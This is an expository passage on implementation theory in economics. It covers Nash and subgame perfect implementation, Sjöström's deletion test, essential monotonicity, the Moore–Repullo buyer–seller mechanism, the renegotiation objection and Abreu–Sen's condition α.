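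King Solomon's rule does not meet the requirement in the first sentence. The impostor ranks the right outcome last, so Bess's set at a is {a} and Anne's set at b is {b}. These two sets have no outcome in common.

In a two-person exchange economy, by contrast, the designer can deter deviations by threatening to give both players nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism in which each player proposes an allocation and reports both players' preferences. If their messages agree and the rule selects the proposed allocation, they get it. If the reports differ only about player 1's preferences, the mechanism treats player 1 as the deviator. Player 1 gets the bundle they proposed for themselves, provided that the preferences player 2 reported for them rank it no higher than the bundle player 2 proposed for them. Player 2 gets nothing. The same applies with the roles reversed, and any other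 disagreement leaves both with nothing. This mechanism implements any monotonic rule that never leaves a player with nothing.

Such examples depend on restricting the possible preferences, because an efficient rule must be dictatorial if every strict ranking can occur. Dutta and Sen used their characterisation to find restrictions that allow efficient rules without a dictator. In *Reconsidering two-agent Nash implementation*, Busetto and Codognato (2009) showed that the conditions in the two original papers are not logically independent. They gave an amended condition that is still necessary and sufficient, and used it to show that dictatorship can be avoided under much weaker restrictions.

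The problem can remain even with a continuum of outcomes. *Compromise by "multimatum"* shows that, for policies between 0 and 1 and a broad class of continuous preferences, one player is a dictator if a continuous mechanism implements an efficient rule. The proof follows the same steps as the one for strict rankings, but it has to construct continuous preferences. If neither player can reach some policy from a given profile, these preferences make that profile an inefficient equilibrium.

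The intersection requirement does not apply to three or more self-interested players. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* shows that a similar requirement applies to any number of players in Berge equilibrium, where each player's opponents jointly do the best they can for that player.

### Finding the sets

Condition μ requires that suitable sets exist but includes no method for finding them. The sets are easy to guess if a rule satisfies no veto power or if there is an obvious mechanism, but the remaining cases are hard. Korpela (2011), in *Four Essays on Implementation Theory*, observes that showing no suitable sets exist is essentially the same task as showing no mechanism exists. A negative answer is therefore hard to prove, because one would have to rule out every possible family of sets.

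Sjöström (1991), in *On the necessary and sufficient conditions for Nash implementation*, solved this problem with a constructive test. It starts with the largest sets that could work and deletes outcomes that would create unwanted equilibria. The procedure for finitely many outcomes is as follows.

1. Start with B⁰, the set of all outcomes. In each round, delete every outcome d that all players find best in the current set in some state where F does not select d. Repeat until there is nothing to delete, and call the remaining set B*.
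2. For each player i and each a in F(θ), start with Cᵢ⁰(a, θ), which contains the members of Lᵢ(a, θ) that are also in B*. In each round, delete every outcome c for which there is a state θ′ where player i finds c best in the current set, all the others find c best in B*, and F does not select c. Repeat until there is nothing to delete, and call the remaining set Cᵢ*(a, θ).
3. Check that B* still contains every outcome F ever selects, that each Cᵢ*(a, θ) still contains a, and that these sets satisfy part (i) of condition μ.

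Several rounds may be needed because deleting a player's favourite outcome makes another outcome the best one left. An outcome that did not have to be deleted in the first round can therefore require deletion in the second.

The test works because no deletion removes an outcome that a valid set could contain. Let B and the sets Cᵢ(a, θ) be any sets that satisfy condition μ. We first show by induction that B ⊆ Bᵏ for every k, where Bᵏ is what remains after k rounds of step 1. This is true for k = 0. Suppose it is true for k, and let d be an outcome deleted in round k + 1. Then there is a state θ′ in which every player finds d best in Bᵏ but F does not select d. If B contained d, every player would also find d best in B, because B ⊆ Bᵏ. Part (iii) would then require F to select d in θ′, a contradiction. So B does not contain d, and B ⊆ Bᵏ⁺¹. Therefore B ⊆ B*.

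The second induction is similar. In state θ, a is best for player i in Cᵢ(a, θ), so this set lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ). It also lies inside B, and so inside B*. Hence Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Cᵢ⁰(a, θ). Suppose that Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Cᵢᵏ(a, θ), and that round k + 1 deletes c because of state θ′. If Cᵢ(a, θ) contained c, player i would find c best in it in θ′, and all the others would find c best in B. By part (ii), F would have to select c in θ′, again a contradiction. So round k + 1 deletes no element of Cᵢ(a, θ) either.

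The surviving sets satisfy parts (ii) and (iii), since otherwise there would be something left to delete. Part (i) is easier to satisfy with larger sets because they give players more ways to object. Suppose the surviving sets fail part (i), so that in some state where F does not select a, every player i likes a at least as much as anything else in Cᵢ*(a, θ). The same would be true of any smaller sets that contain a. Since all valid sets must lie within the surviving ones, no valid sets can exist. The rule therefore satisfies condition μ exactly when the surviving sets pass step 3.

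The same reasoning covers the extra requirement for two players. An outcome w that satisfies part (iv) with the smaller sets also belongs to the larger sets. If both players find w best in the larger sets in some state, they also find it best in the smaller sets, so F must already select w in that state.

Korpela uses the test to reduce condition μ to a single condition, *generalised monotonicity*. It requires every Cᵢ*(a, θ) to contain a, and is otherwise Maskin monotonicity with Cᵢ*(a, θ) replacing Lᵢ(a, θ) on the left of the inclusion. On this view, no veto power mainly serves to make deletions unnecessary. If F satisfies no veto power, nothing is deleted, and generalised monotonicity coincides with Maskin monotonicity.

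### An example with two rounds

Consider three players, four outcomes and three states. Players 2 and 3 always have the same ranking.

| State | Player 1 | Players 2 and 3 | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | d, a, b, c | b, c, a, d | a |
| θ₂ | d, c, b, a | c, d, a, b | d |
| θ₃ | d, c, b, a | b, a, d, c | d |

This rule is monotonic. When the state changes from θ₁ to θ₂ or θ₃, player 1 moves b and c above a, which justifies dropping a. When it changes from θ₂ or θ₃ to θ₁, players 2 and 3 move d to the bottom, which justifies dropping d. But the rule violates the no-veto-power condition in every state, because it never selects the shared favourite of players 2 and 3.

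Step 1 deletes nothing because the three players never all share a favourite, so B* contains all four outcomes. Step 2 removes nothing from the sets of players 2 and 3, because that would require player 1 and one of them to share a favourite. Player 1's sets at d also stay intact, because they contain all four outcomes and player 1 always likes d best. The only set that changes is player 1's set at a in θ₁, which starts as {a, b, c}.

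- Round 1: in θ₂, player 1 finds c best in {a, b, c}, and the other two rank c first overall. The rule selects d, so we delete c. Outcome b survives this round. Players 2 and 3 do rank b first in θ₃, but player 1 would rather have c.
- Round 2: the set is now {a, b}. In θ₃, player 1 finds b best in it, and the others rank b first overall. The rule selects d, so we delete b.
- Round 3: only a remains, and there is nothing more to delete.

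Comparing θ₁ with θ₃ shows that the rule violates part (i). Player 1's surviving set at a is {a}, while players 2 and 3 each have {a, d} and prefer a to d in θ₃. So a is every player's best option in their own set in θ₃, but the rule does not select a there. Because part (i) fails, no mechanism can implement the rule.

Stopping after one round would have led us to the wrong conclusion. Player 1's set would have been {a, b}, so player 1 could have objected to a in θ₃ by asking for b. But players 2 and 3 would have been happy with b, so the objection would have produced a new unwanted equilibrium.

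The rule becomes implementable if players 2 and 3 instead rank b, d, a, c in θ₃, so that they prefer d to a. The deletions are the same as before, but either player can now object to a in θ₃ by asking for d. All the other comparisons also pass. The rule still violates the no-veto-power condition in every state, so Maskin's theorem does not cover it.

### Essential monotonicity

The deletions become simpler when the designer can rule out very few preferences. In 1992, Vladimir Danilov published a condition that needs no rounds at all. Take an outcome a in F(θ) and another outcome c in Lᵢ(a, θ), possibly a itself. Call c *essential* for player i if there is a state θ″ in which F selects c and

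Lᵢ(c, θ″) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ).

Let Eᵢ(a, θ) be the set of essential outcomes in Lᵢ(a, θ). The rule F is *essentially monotonic* if, whenever F selects a in θ and Eᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i, F also selects a in θ′. Danilov proved that if there are at least three players and every combination of strict rankings can occur, a rule is Nash implementable if and only if it is essentially monotonic.

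In Maskin's voting example, c, the outcome that caused the problem, is not essential for voter 1 in {a, c}. The rule selects c only when voter 1 ranks it first, and voter 1's lower contour set at c is then {a, b, c}, which is not contained in {a, c}.

For a monotonic rule on Danilov's domain, the essential outcomes are exactly those that survive the first round of deletion. Suppose c is essential because of state θ″, and let θ′ be any state in which player i finds c best in Lᵢ(a, θ) and everyone else ranks it top. Then each player's lower contour set at c in θ′ contains the one in θ″. Monotonicity therefore requires F to select c in θ′, so c survives. This argument that essential outcomes survive holds on any domain.

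Conversely, suppose c survives. If every strict ranking is possible, there is a state in which player i's lower contour set at c is exactly Lᵢ(a, θ) and all other players rank c first. Since c survives, F must select it in that state, which makes c essential. Maskin and Sjostrom use such states to show that if a rule passes the test after one round, a second round would delete nothing.

For voting rules that treat all candidates alike, the condition is simpler still. Hervé Moulin had shown in 1983 that if there are at least three voters and all strict rankings are possible, such a rule is Nash implementable exactly when it is Maskin monotonic. Suppose F selects a in θ, and in θ′ voter i finds c best in Lᵢ(a, θ) while everyone else ranks c first. If we swap a and c in all the rankings of θ′, every candidate that a voter ranked below a in θ is still below a, so monotonicity requires F to select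 a. Since the rule treats the candidates alike, it must then select c in θ′, so there is nothing to delete.

Takehiko Yamato showed in 1992 that, on smaller domains, essential monotonicity is still sufficient for implementation with three or more players, but necessary only if enough different preferences are possible. The modified three-state rule above is implementable but not essentially monotonic. The only essential outcome in any player's lower contour set at a in θ₁ is a itself, so essential monotonicity would require the rule to select a in every state, but the rule selects d in two of them.

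## Mechanisms with several stages, 1988

Condition μ limits which rules a designer can implement if players may end up at any Nash equilibrium. Moore and Repullo had already shown in 1988 that a designer can implement many rules that are not Maskin monotonic by having players move in several stages and assuming that they play a subgame perfect equilibrium. Some of these mechanisms are simple enough to write into a contract.

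### A price equal to the buyer's value

A seller has an item that costs nothing to supply. It is worth 14 to the buyer in state H and 10 in state L. Both parties know the state, but no court can verify it. The rule requires them to trade at a price equal to the buyer's value. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) takes this example from Oliver Hart and John Moore.

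Such a rule is useful if the seller can improve the item beforehand. Suppose raising its value from 10 to 14 costs the seller 3. The improvement is worthwhile, but the seller will make it only if it raises the price by more than 3.

The rule is not monotonic. Let q be the probability of trade and t the buyer's payment. In L, the buyer likes (q, t) no better than trade at 10 if 10q − t ≤ 0, or t ≥ 10q. In H, trade at 10 gives the buyer a gain of 4, so the condition is 14q − t ≤ 4, or t ≥ 14q − 4. Since q is at most 1, 14q − 4 is never more than 10q, so the buyer's lower contour set in H contains the one in L. The seller cares only about money and has the same preferences in both states. Monotonicity would therefore require the rule to select trade at 10 in H as well.

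The problem arises only when the price is too low. A buyer who has to pay 14 would rather not trade in L but is indifferent in H, so the buyer can object to a price that is too high. A seller who receives 10 in H has no such preference reversal.

### The three-stage mechanism

The following mechanism implements the rule in subgame perfect equilibrium. F now denotes a sum of money greater than 2, not a social choice rule.

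1. The buyer announces H or L. After H, they trade at 14 and the game ends.
2. After L, the seller can agree, in which case they trade at 10, or challenge the announcement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine F and can then buy the item at 12. If the buyer accepts this offer, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade, the seller also pays F, and a third party keeps both fines.

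| Course of play | Buyer in H | Seller in H | Buyer in L | Seller in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces H | 0 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer announces L, seller agrees | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Seller challenges, buyer accepts the offer | 2 − F | 12 + F | −2 − F | 12 + F |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses the offer | −F | −F | −F | −F |

We solve the game from the end. In H, a challenged buyer has already lost the fine and gains 2 by accepting the offer. The seller foresees this and challenges, since 12 + F is more than 10. Announcing L would therefore leave the buyer with 2 − F, which is negative, while announcing H gives 0. The buyer announces H and pays 14.

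In L, a challenged buyer refuses, because the item is worth only 10. The seller would lose both F and the sale by challenging, and so agrees to an announcement of L. The buyer announces L and pays 10, because this gives a payoff of 0, while announcing H gives −4.

The offer must lie between 10 and 14 so that the buyer accepts it only after lying. The fine F must exceed 2 so that a lying buyer, who pays 12 + F in total, pays more than the honest price of 14. The seller's fine is not strictly necessary here, because a seller who makes a false challenge already loses a sale at 10.

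Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, prove that the design works for any finite list of values and any price that never falls as the value rises. The counter-offer lies between the announced value and the next higher value. The buyer's fine is large enough if it exceeds the difference between the highest price and the lowest counter-offer.

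### What a challenge adds

In a mechanism with simultaneous moves, a deviation by the seller leads directly to an outcome. The seller ranks all outcomes the same way in H and L, so a deviation that does not benefit the seller in L does not do so in H either. A challenge instead leads to a new game, which the buyer plays differently in the two states. Given the buyer's reply, the seller chooses between a sale at 10 and a loss of F in L, and between a sale at 10 and a sale at 12 plus the fine in H.

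The mechanism still requires the buyer's preferences to reverse between L and H. In L, a buyer who has paid the fine prefers no trade to buying at 12, while in H the buyer prefers buying at 12. Neither outcome occurs in equilibrium.

Subgame perfection is essential because in H the mechanism also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer announces L and plans to refuse any offer, and the seller does not challenge. The buyer gets the item for 10, and the seller has no reason to challenge because, given the buyer's plan, doing so would cost the seller F. This profile passes the inclusion test at the start of the game but fails it in the subgame after a challenge, where the buyer's opportunity set contains a purchase at 12 that the buyer prefers in H to refusing.

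### Condition C

Moore and Repullo turned this idea into a general requirement. A rule satisfies *condition C* if, for every outcome a that it selects in θ but not in θ′, there is a finite sequence of outcomes a₀ = a, a₁, …, aₘ = x, aₘ₊₁ = y, with m at least 1, such that:

- (1) for each k from 0 to m − 1, some player j(k) likes aₖ at least as much as aₖ₊₁ in θ;
- (2) some player j(m) likes x at least as much as y in θ, but strictly prefers y to x in θ′.

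A single upper limit on m must also apply to all such cases. Outcomes in the sequence may repeat. Monotonicity is the special case in which x is always a itself, so the reversal must involve the selected outcome. Under condition C, the reversal can involve other outcomes, provided that a chain of comparisons in θ connects it to a.

In the buyer–seller example, let θ = L and θ′ = H. The first outcome, a, is trade at 10. The next, x, is no trade with both players fined, and the last, y, is the purchase at 12 with the fine going to the seller. The seller prefers a to x in L, and the buyer's ranking of x and y reverses from L to H.

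If a mechanism with finitely many stages implements a rule in subgame perfect equilibrium, the rule satisfies condition C. To prove this, one takes an equilibrium s that produces a in θ and finds a point at which some player gains by deviating from s in θ′.

1. Look at the first stage, and replace each later subgame by the outcome that s produces there. Consider the subgames that a single player can reach by deviating from s, along with the one that s itself reaches.
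2. Suppose all these outcomes are still equilibrium outcomes of their subgames in θ′. Since a is not an equilibrium outcome of the whole game in θ′, some player must gain by deviating at the first stage. This gives a reversal between a and the outcome of the deviation, and the sequence ends.
3. Otherwise, one of the subgames has an outcome a₁ that is no longer an equilibrium outcome there in θ′. The player who could have moved the game there likes a at least as much as a₁ in θ, because s was an equilibrium. Repeat the argument with a₁ and this subgame, which has fewer stages left.

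The search must end because the number of stages is finite. We can restart the argument in step 3 only because the part of a subgame perfect equilibrium that follows any history is itself a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game that starts there. We can call this property *dissectibility*.

Condition C is not sufficient. King Solomon's rule satisfies it, but no mechanism with only the three outcomes a, b and c can implement the rule, whatever the number of stages, since every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. When Anne is the mother, she prefers keeping the child (a) to giving it to Bess (b). Her ranking of b and c reverses when she is the impostor, so the sequence a, b, c meets both requirements of the condition. Bess's preferences provide the corresponding sequence for b.

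### How much becomes implementable

For three or more players, Moore and Repullo proved that condition C is sufficient if the designer can also offer suitable rewards. This requires a set B that contains all the outcomes in the sequences. In every state, each player must have a favourite in B, no two players may share one, and none of these favourites may appear in a sequence.

The general mechanism starts with the same announcements as the canonical one. If all but one announce θ and a, and the dissenter announces a state θ′ in which the rule does not select a, the game continues only if the dissenter is the player j(0) from the relevant sequence. At each later stage k, players announce zero, raise a flag or name a positive integer. If everyone announces zero, or if the only player who does not is someone other than j(k), the outcome is aₖ. If j(k) is the only one who does not announce zero,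 the game moves to the next stage or, if this is the last stage, the outcome is y. If all players, or all but one, raise flags, j(k − 1) may pick any outcome in B. In the remaining cases, the player who named the highest integer picks the outcome.

We can check this mechanism by working backwards from the last stage. If the dissenter is telling the truth, j(m) prefers y to x at that stage, so everyone choosing zero is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium left is for everyone to raise a flag, which lets j(m − 1) pick a favourite. One stage earlier, j(m − 1) would rather continue than accept aₘ₋₁, so everyone choosing zero is not an equilibrium there either. The same argument applies at each earlier stage, back to stage 1, where j(0) gets to pick, which makes the original challenge worthwhile. If the dissenter is lying, everyone choosing zero is an equilibrium at every stage. This leads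 to a₁, which j(0) likes no better than a, so j(0) has no reason to lie.

The conditions are easy to meet when there is money, or another divisible private good, that everyone always wants more of. Each player would then most like to have all of it, so no two players have the same favourite outcome. With three or more players and mild further assumptions, a mechanism with at most three stages can implement any rule that always leaves everyone with some of the good. The third stage is needed only if everyone strictly prefers x to a in every available reversal. The sequence then goes through an efficient outcome b that one player likes no better than a. Since b is efficient, somebody else must prefer it to x.

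When there are only two players and their announcements disagree, the designer cannot tell which of them deviated. Moore and Repullo therefore add an outcome that both players find worse than anything in the sequences, such as destroying the money, and impose it if the first announcements disagree. This works for any social choice function that meets the conditions. But if a rule selects several outcomes in one state, there can be an unwanted equilibrium in which the players randomise over which outcome to announce and sometimes announce different ones.

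Moore and Repullo admit that their general mechanisms show "what is possible, not what is realistic". They also give a much simpler mechanism for decisions involving money, similar to the buyer–seller mechanism. Each person in turn announces their own preferences, and another person may challenge the announcement. The challenged person then chooses between two options, and the choice reveals whether the announcement was true. With more than two people, only one other person needs to know each player's preferences, and any fines can go to a third player. With this mechanism, the designer can charge households for a bridge according to how much they value it. A monotonic rule could not charge a household more if the value it placed on the bridge rose from 1 to 100 and nothing else changed.

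Another application is a contract between two partners who share the returns of a risky project. A payment that varies with the state is not monotonic, because one partner always wants it higher and the other lower. But if people become less averse to risk as they get richer, a change in wealth alters how they rank two uncertain payments, which provides the required preference reversal. With three or more consumers, the original Walrasian rule is also implementable, without the modification that makes it monotonic.

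The results are weaker for votes among a few candidates, where there is nothing to reward players with. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen soon narrowed this gap by adding a requirement to the sequence.

### What the mechanism takes for granted

The seller's challenge works because the state is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues showed that even slight doubts can undermine truth-telling. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which such mechanisms often failed.

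Players must also expect rational play after a move that rational players would not have made. In H, a rational buyer would not announce L. If the buyer does so anyway, the seller has to trust the same buyer to act rationally at the next stage. With a fine of 3, challenging gives the seller 15 if the buyer accepts the offer and −3 if not, while not challenging gives a certain 10. To challenge, the seller therefore has to be at least 72% sure (13/18) that the buyer will accept.

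Refusing would cost the buyer 2 and the seller 18. In the model of retaliation that Fehr and colleagues use, an aggrieved buyer refuses if willing to give up more than a ninth of a unit to take one unit from the seller. Moore and Repullo found subgame perfection "rather compelling" where players take turns, but this defence assumes that players care only about money.

Finally, the fines must be large enough, and the players must believe they will have to pay them. If values ranged from 10 to 50 and the lowest counter-offer were 12, a single fine for all lies would have to exceed 38. The buyer might not have that much. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a designer with goals of their own may also be reluctant to carry out a harmful threat.

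### The renegotiation objection

After a refused offer, the item stays with a seller who has no use for it. Both players would gain by ignoring the contract and trading. *Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore 1999, first drafted in 1987) shows that the possibility of such renegotiation can make a mechanism fail, even if renegotiation never happens in equilibrium.

Suppose the players would split the gains from such a trade equally, at a price of 7 in H and 5 in L. A challenged buyer in H now refuses the offer at 12 and buys at 7. The seller would get 7 − F by challenging and 10 by not challenging, and so does not challenge. The buyer can therefore announce L in both states and always pay 10.

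Lowering the offer to 6 and raising the fine to 9 solves this particular problem. The buyer again accepts in H, where the alternative is to pay 7, and refuses in L, where the alternative is to pay 5. The seller gains from a justified challenge and loses from a false one, and lying leaves the buyer with −1. But it relies on a third party who keeps the fines after a refusal, since two players on their own would not agree to throw money away.

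Without a third party, no mechanism can implement the rule if both players are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs. Let w be the outcome when the buyer plays as in L and the seller plays as in H, a mixed profile like the one in condition μ2. In H the buyer could reach w by deviating, so w must end up costing the buyer at least 14. In L the seller could reach w by deviating, so w must end up earning the seller at most 10. The final payment after w must therefore be at least 4 higher in H than in L. If w is trade at a fixed price, the payment is the same in both states. If w is no trade, renegotiation makes the payment only 2 higher in H, and a lottery between such outcomes cannot do better. The seller can recover at most half the value of an improvement, so will not spend 3 to raise the item's value by 4.

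Joel Watson questioned this framework in 2002 with "non-forcing" contracts, which leave the decision to trade to the players instead of having a court impose it. Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, replied that such contracts also have undesirable equilibria when they go beyond Maskin and Moore's limits, so they do not help with full implementation.

The most direct reply to the objection is to bring in a third party, who only needs to accept the money and does not need to know the state. Maskin and Sjöström report a 1999 theorem by Sjöström that gives broadly positive results for economies with three or more people, using a mechanism that does not depend on how they would renegotiate. The third party might collude with one of the others, but Sjöström's mechanism withstands collusion if the colluders cannot make binding agreements with each other.

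If the players are risk-averse, another solution is for them to pay each other fines of random size. A suitable lottery is worth nothing to the recipient but still hurts the payer. Maskin and Moore show that two risk-averse players can use such fines to implement exactly the price rule in the example. The draw must be mechanical and immediate, so that the players have no time to renegotiate. Maskin and Moore disagreed about whether this is practical.

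Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question the objection by asking why rational players don't rule out renegotiation if it is harmful. The usual answer is that courts act only if someone sues, so nobody prevents two willing parties from replacing their contract. Maskin and Tirole suggest registering the contract publicly and adding a clause under which either party can collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract. Each would then have a reason to betray any new agreement. Hart pointed out that the parties could get around the clause by trading through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole answered that the contract could also ban such trades, but only after a deviation, so that the ban would not block legitimate business in equilibrium.

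Moore argued in a separate paper with Hart that rational parties cannot always commit themselves in this way. Maskin and Tirole agree that renegotiation is common in practice, but think economists still lack a theory of why fully rational people would leave themselves open to it.

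## The exact condition for subgame perfect implementation, 1990 to 2007

King Solomon's rule satisfies condition C, yet no mechanism with his three outcomes implements it, so a chain of outcomes that ends in a preference reversal is not enough. In 1990, Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen found most of what was missing, and Hannu Vartiainen later found the rest. Their proofs divide equilibria into stages and recombine them one stage at a time, which is possible with subgame perfect equilibria but not with Nash equilibria.

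### Taking an equilibrium apart and putting it together

A *history* lists everything the players have done up to some point. In these mechanisms several players may move at once within a stage, but everyone knows the history when each stage starts, so a subgame begins at every history. Subgame perfect equilibria are dissectible (the nonstandard term introduced above) because every subgame of the game left after a cut is also a subgame of the original.

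Nash equilibria can fall apart when cut. Palfrey gives a small example with three players.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | b |
| θ′ | a, b, c | b, c, a | a, c, b | a |

Player 1 either picks b, which ends the game, or passes, which lets player 3 choose between a and c. In θ player 3 would choose c, so player 1 picks b. In θ′ player 3 would choose a, so player 1 passes and the outcome is a. The mechanism therefore implements the rule in subgame perfect equilibrium. The rule is not monotonic, because it selects b in θ but not in θ′, although player 3 ranks b last in both states and the other players' preferences do not change. θ′ also has a Nash equilibrium in which player 3 plans to choose c and player 1 picks b. Subgame perfection rules it out, because after a pass player 3 would do better by choosing a.

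A strategy profile s passes the *stage test* at a history if no player gains by changing only their move there, when everyone follows s afterwards. In a mechanism with finitely many stages, a profile is subgame perfect exactly when it passes the stage test at every history. A subgame perfect equilibrium must pass because changing one move is one way of deviating. The converse follows by induction on the number of stages left.

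1. With one stage left, the stage test is just the definition of Nash equilibrium.
2. Suppose the claim holds for games with up to k stages, and let s pass the test at every history of a game with k + 1. Then s is subgame perfect in every subgame that begins after the first stage.
3. Now let player i deviate in any way, over as many stages as they like, and let y be the history after the first stage. The others still follow s, so from y player i can get nothing better than the outcome s produces there. By the stage test at the start, i likes that outcome no better than the outcome of s itself. So the deviation does not pay.

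Player i's opportunity set at the start of the game is the union of i's opportunity sets at the histories i can move to. Each of these sets lies inside i's lower contour set at the outcome s produces from that history, and this lower contour set lies inside the one at the outcome of the whole game. The second inclusion relies on transitive preferences, so the argument may not carry over to people whose choices follow no fixed ranking.

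We can therefore build an equilibrium backwards. We choose an equilibrium for each subgame that can follow the first stage, replace the subgame with that equilibrium's outcome, and find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting one-stage game. The textbook chapter *Subgame perfection* uses this step for games in which one player moves at a time. We can also replace one equilibrium of a subgame with another that has the same outcome without affecting earlier play.

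### Condition α

Abreu and Sen (1990) described their condition, in the subtitle of their paper, as "necessary and almost sufficient". A rule F satisfies *condition α* if there is a set D of outcomes, containing everything F ever selects, with the following property. Whenever F selects a in θ but not in θ′, there are players h(0), …, h(K) and outcomes d(0) = a, d(1), …, d(K + 1) in D such that:

- α(i): in θ, player h(k) likes d(k) at least as much as d(k + 1), for each k from 0 to K;
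- α(ii): in θ′, player h(K) strictly prefers d(K + 1) to d(K);
- α(iii): in θ′, player h(k) does not find d(k) best in D, for each k from 0 to K;
- α(iv): if every player other than h(K) finds d(K + 1) best in D in θ′, then either K = 0 or h(K − 1) and h(K) are different players.

The first two parts restate condition C. The other two are new and restrict which players may appear in the sequence. In Palfrey's example, the sequence that justifies dropping b in θ′ has players 1 and 3 and outcomes b, c and a.

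If K = 0, part (i) requires h(0) to like a at least as much as d(1) in θ, and part (ii) requires h(0) to prefer d(1) to a in θ′. This is the preference reversal that Maskin monotonicity requires. Part (iii) then follows from part (ii), and part (iv) holds automatically. So if K = 0 always works for a rule, the rule is monotonic, at least over the outcomes in D. This is why Palfrey renamed condition α "indirect monotonicity".

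### Deriving the sequence from a mechanism

Suppose a mechanism implements F in subgame perfect equilibrium, and let D contain every outcome the mechanism can produce. Like Vartiainen, we require every subgame to have an equilibrium in every state. Let s be an equilibrium in state θ that produces a, and suppose F does not select a in state θ′.

The argument follows deviations as the proof for condition C did, but it looks only at players who do not find the current outcome best, which gives part (iii). At each step we stand at a history y. The profile s produces some outcome d from there, and d is not an equilibrium outcome of the subgame at y in θ′. At the start of the game, d is a. If s leads next to a history where d still fails in θ′, we move along to it and record nothing. Otherwise, some player i who does not find d best in D in θ′ can change their move at y and reach a history y′ with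 one of two properties:

- (A) The outcome d′ that s produces from y′ is not an equilibrium outcome there in θ′.
- (B) It is an equilibrium outcome there in θ′, and player i strictly prefers it to d in θ′.

We record the player i and the outcome d′. In case (A) we repeat the argument from y′, and in case (B) we stop. If the game is over at y′, we treat its outcome as an equilibrium outcome.

If no such player existed, we could build a profile for θ′ that makes d an equilibrium outcome, which it is not. In this profile, everyone moves at y as in s. After a deviation at y by a player who does not find d best, s would lead to an outcome that survives in θ′ and that this player does not prefer to d, so we use an equilibrium with that outcome. We do the same on the path of s. Everywhere else, we can use any equilibrium, because players who already have their favourite outcome in D cannot gain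 whatever comes next. The resulting profile passes the stage test at y and is subgame perfect afterwards.

Parts (i) and (ii) then follow as they did for condition C. Abreu and Sen also considered mechanisms with infinitely many stages, and the conclusion holds for these too.

Part (iv) concerns sequences that end with a run of two or more moves by the same player. We can often merge these moves into one. In θ, by part (i), this player likes each outcome of the run no better than the one before, and so likes the last no better than the first. If they strictly prefer the last to the first in θ′, a single move can replace the run, and that move either comes first in the sequence or follows another player's move. Merging may fail if the player gains in θ′ only compared with an outcome in the middle of the run. Vartiainen handles such cases by returning to the mechanism and considering every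 outcome the player could reach alone.

### The buyer and the seller again

The earlier sequence for the buyer and the seller, which justifies dropping trade at 10 in H, has K = 1. The seller is h(0) and moves from trade at 10 to a refused offer. The buyer is h(1) and moves from there to the purchase at 12. The buyer's first move in the mechanism is not part of the sequence, because announcing H instead of L would only raise the price.

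Part (iii) holds, since the seller in H could do better than a sale at 10 and the buyer could do better than losing a fine. Part (iv) also applies, because with a fine above 2, the seller's favourite outcome in the mechanism is selling at 12 and collecting the fine. The last two movers are different people, as part (iv) then requires.

In the other direction, the rule selects a price of 14 in H and drops it in L. Now the buyer makes both moves. In the equilibrium for H, a false announcement of L leads to a challenge, which the buyer accepts, so d(1) is the purchase at 12 with a fine. In L the buyer would refuse that offer, so d(2) is no trade with both fined. If the fine is less than 4, we can merge the two moves, because a buyer in L would rather pay the fine than overpay by 4. With a larger fine we cannot merge them, but the sequence still satisfies part (iv) because a refused offer is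 far from the seller's favourite outcome.

### Why no veto power completes the condition

Abreu and Sen proved that with at least three players, a rule can be implemented in subgame perfect equilibrium if it satisfies condition α and no veto power for the same set D. This has the same form as Maskin's theorem, with condition α in place of monotonicity. Abreu and Sen used the general mechanism of Moore and Repullo, who had assumed that every player has a different favourite outcome. Parts (iii) and (iv) of condition α make that assumption unnecessary.

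Let the true state be θ′, and suppose everyone announces θ and an outcome a that F does not select in θ′. If K = 0, player h(0) can object and obtain d(1), which is better than a. If K is larger, h(0) can announce θ′ and start the later stages. In stage k, zeros lead to d(k), and flags let h(k − 1) pick any outcome in D. Player h(k) alone can move play to the next stage, or to d(K + 1) after the last stage.

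We want to show that every equilibrium of the subgame at stage k gives h(k − 1) a favourite outcome in D. The proof is by induction on the stages left, starting from stage K. There are four possibilities at each stage:

- *Flags.* Player h(k − 1) picks the outcome, so the claim holds.
- *Unanimous zeros.* This is not an equilibrium. At the last stage, h(K) prefers d(K + 1) to d(K) by part (ii). Earlier, h(k) can move play on and get a favourite outcome by the induction hypothesis, whereas d(k) is not one by part (iii).
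- *Only h(k) declines to announce zero.* Any other player could start an integer contest and win it, so all the others must already have a favourite outcome. Before the last stage, so does h(k), by the induction hypothesis. At the last stage, part (iv) ensures that either h(K − 1) is someone other than h(K), and so is content, or the others are not all content and this is no equilibrium.
- *Anything else.* Either everyone can win an integer contest, so everyone has a favourite, or everyone but one player other than h(k) can start one. In that case h(k) would have to find d(k) best, contrary to part (iii).

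At stage 1, the claim is that player h(0) gets a favourite outcome by challenging. By part (iii), a is not one of h(0)'s favourite outcomes, so the false agreement breaks down. Without part (iv), the same player could move at both of the last two stages and would get d(K + 1) by going on. The player prefers d(K + 1) to d(K), but might like it less than d(K − 1), and would then have no reason to go on from stage K − 1.

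Other equilibria at the initial stage require at least all players but one to share a favourite outcome, which F then selects by no veto power. Where F selects several outcomes, the players still have to agree on which one to announce. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) points out that the general mechanism was not designed to prevent failures of this coordination. The paper uses a "price-and-choose" mechanism for sharing risk, in which players post price schedules in turn and the last mover selects the allocation.

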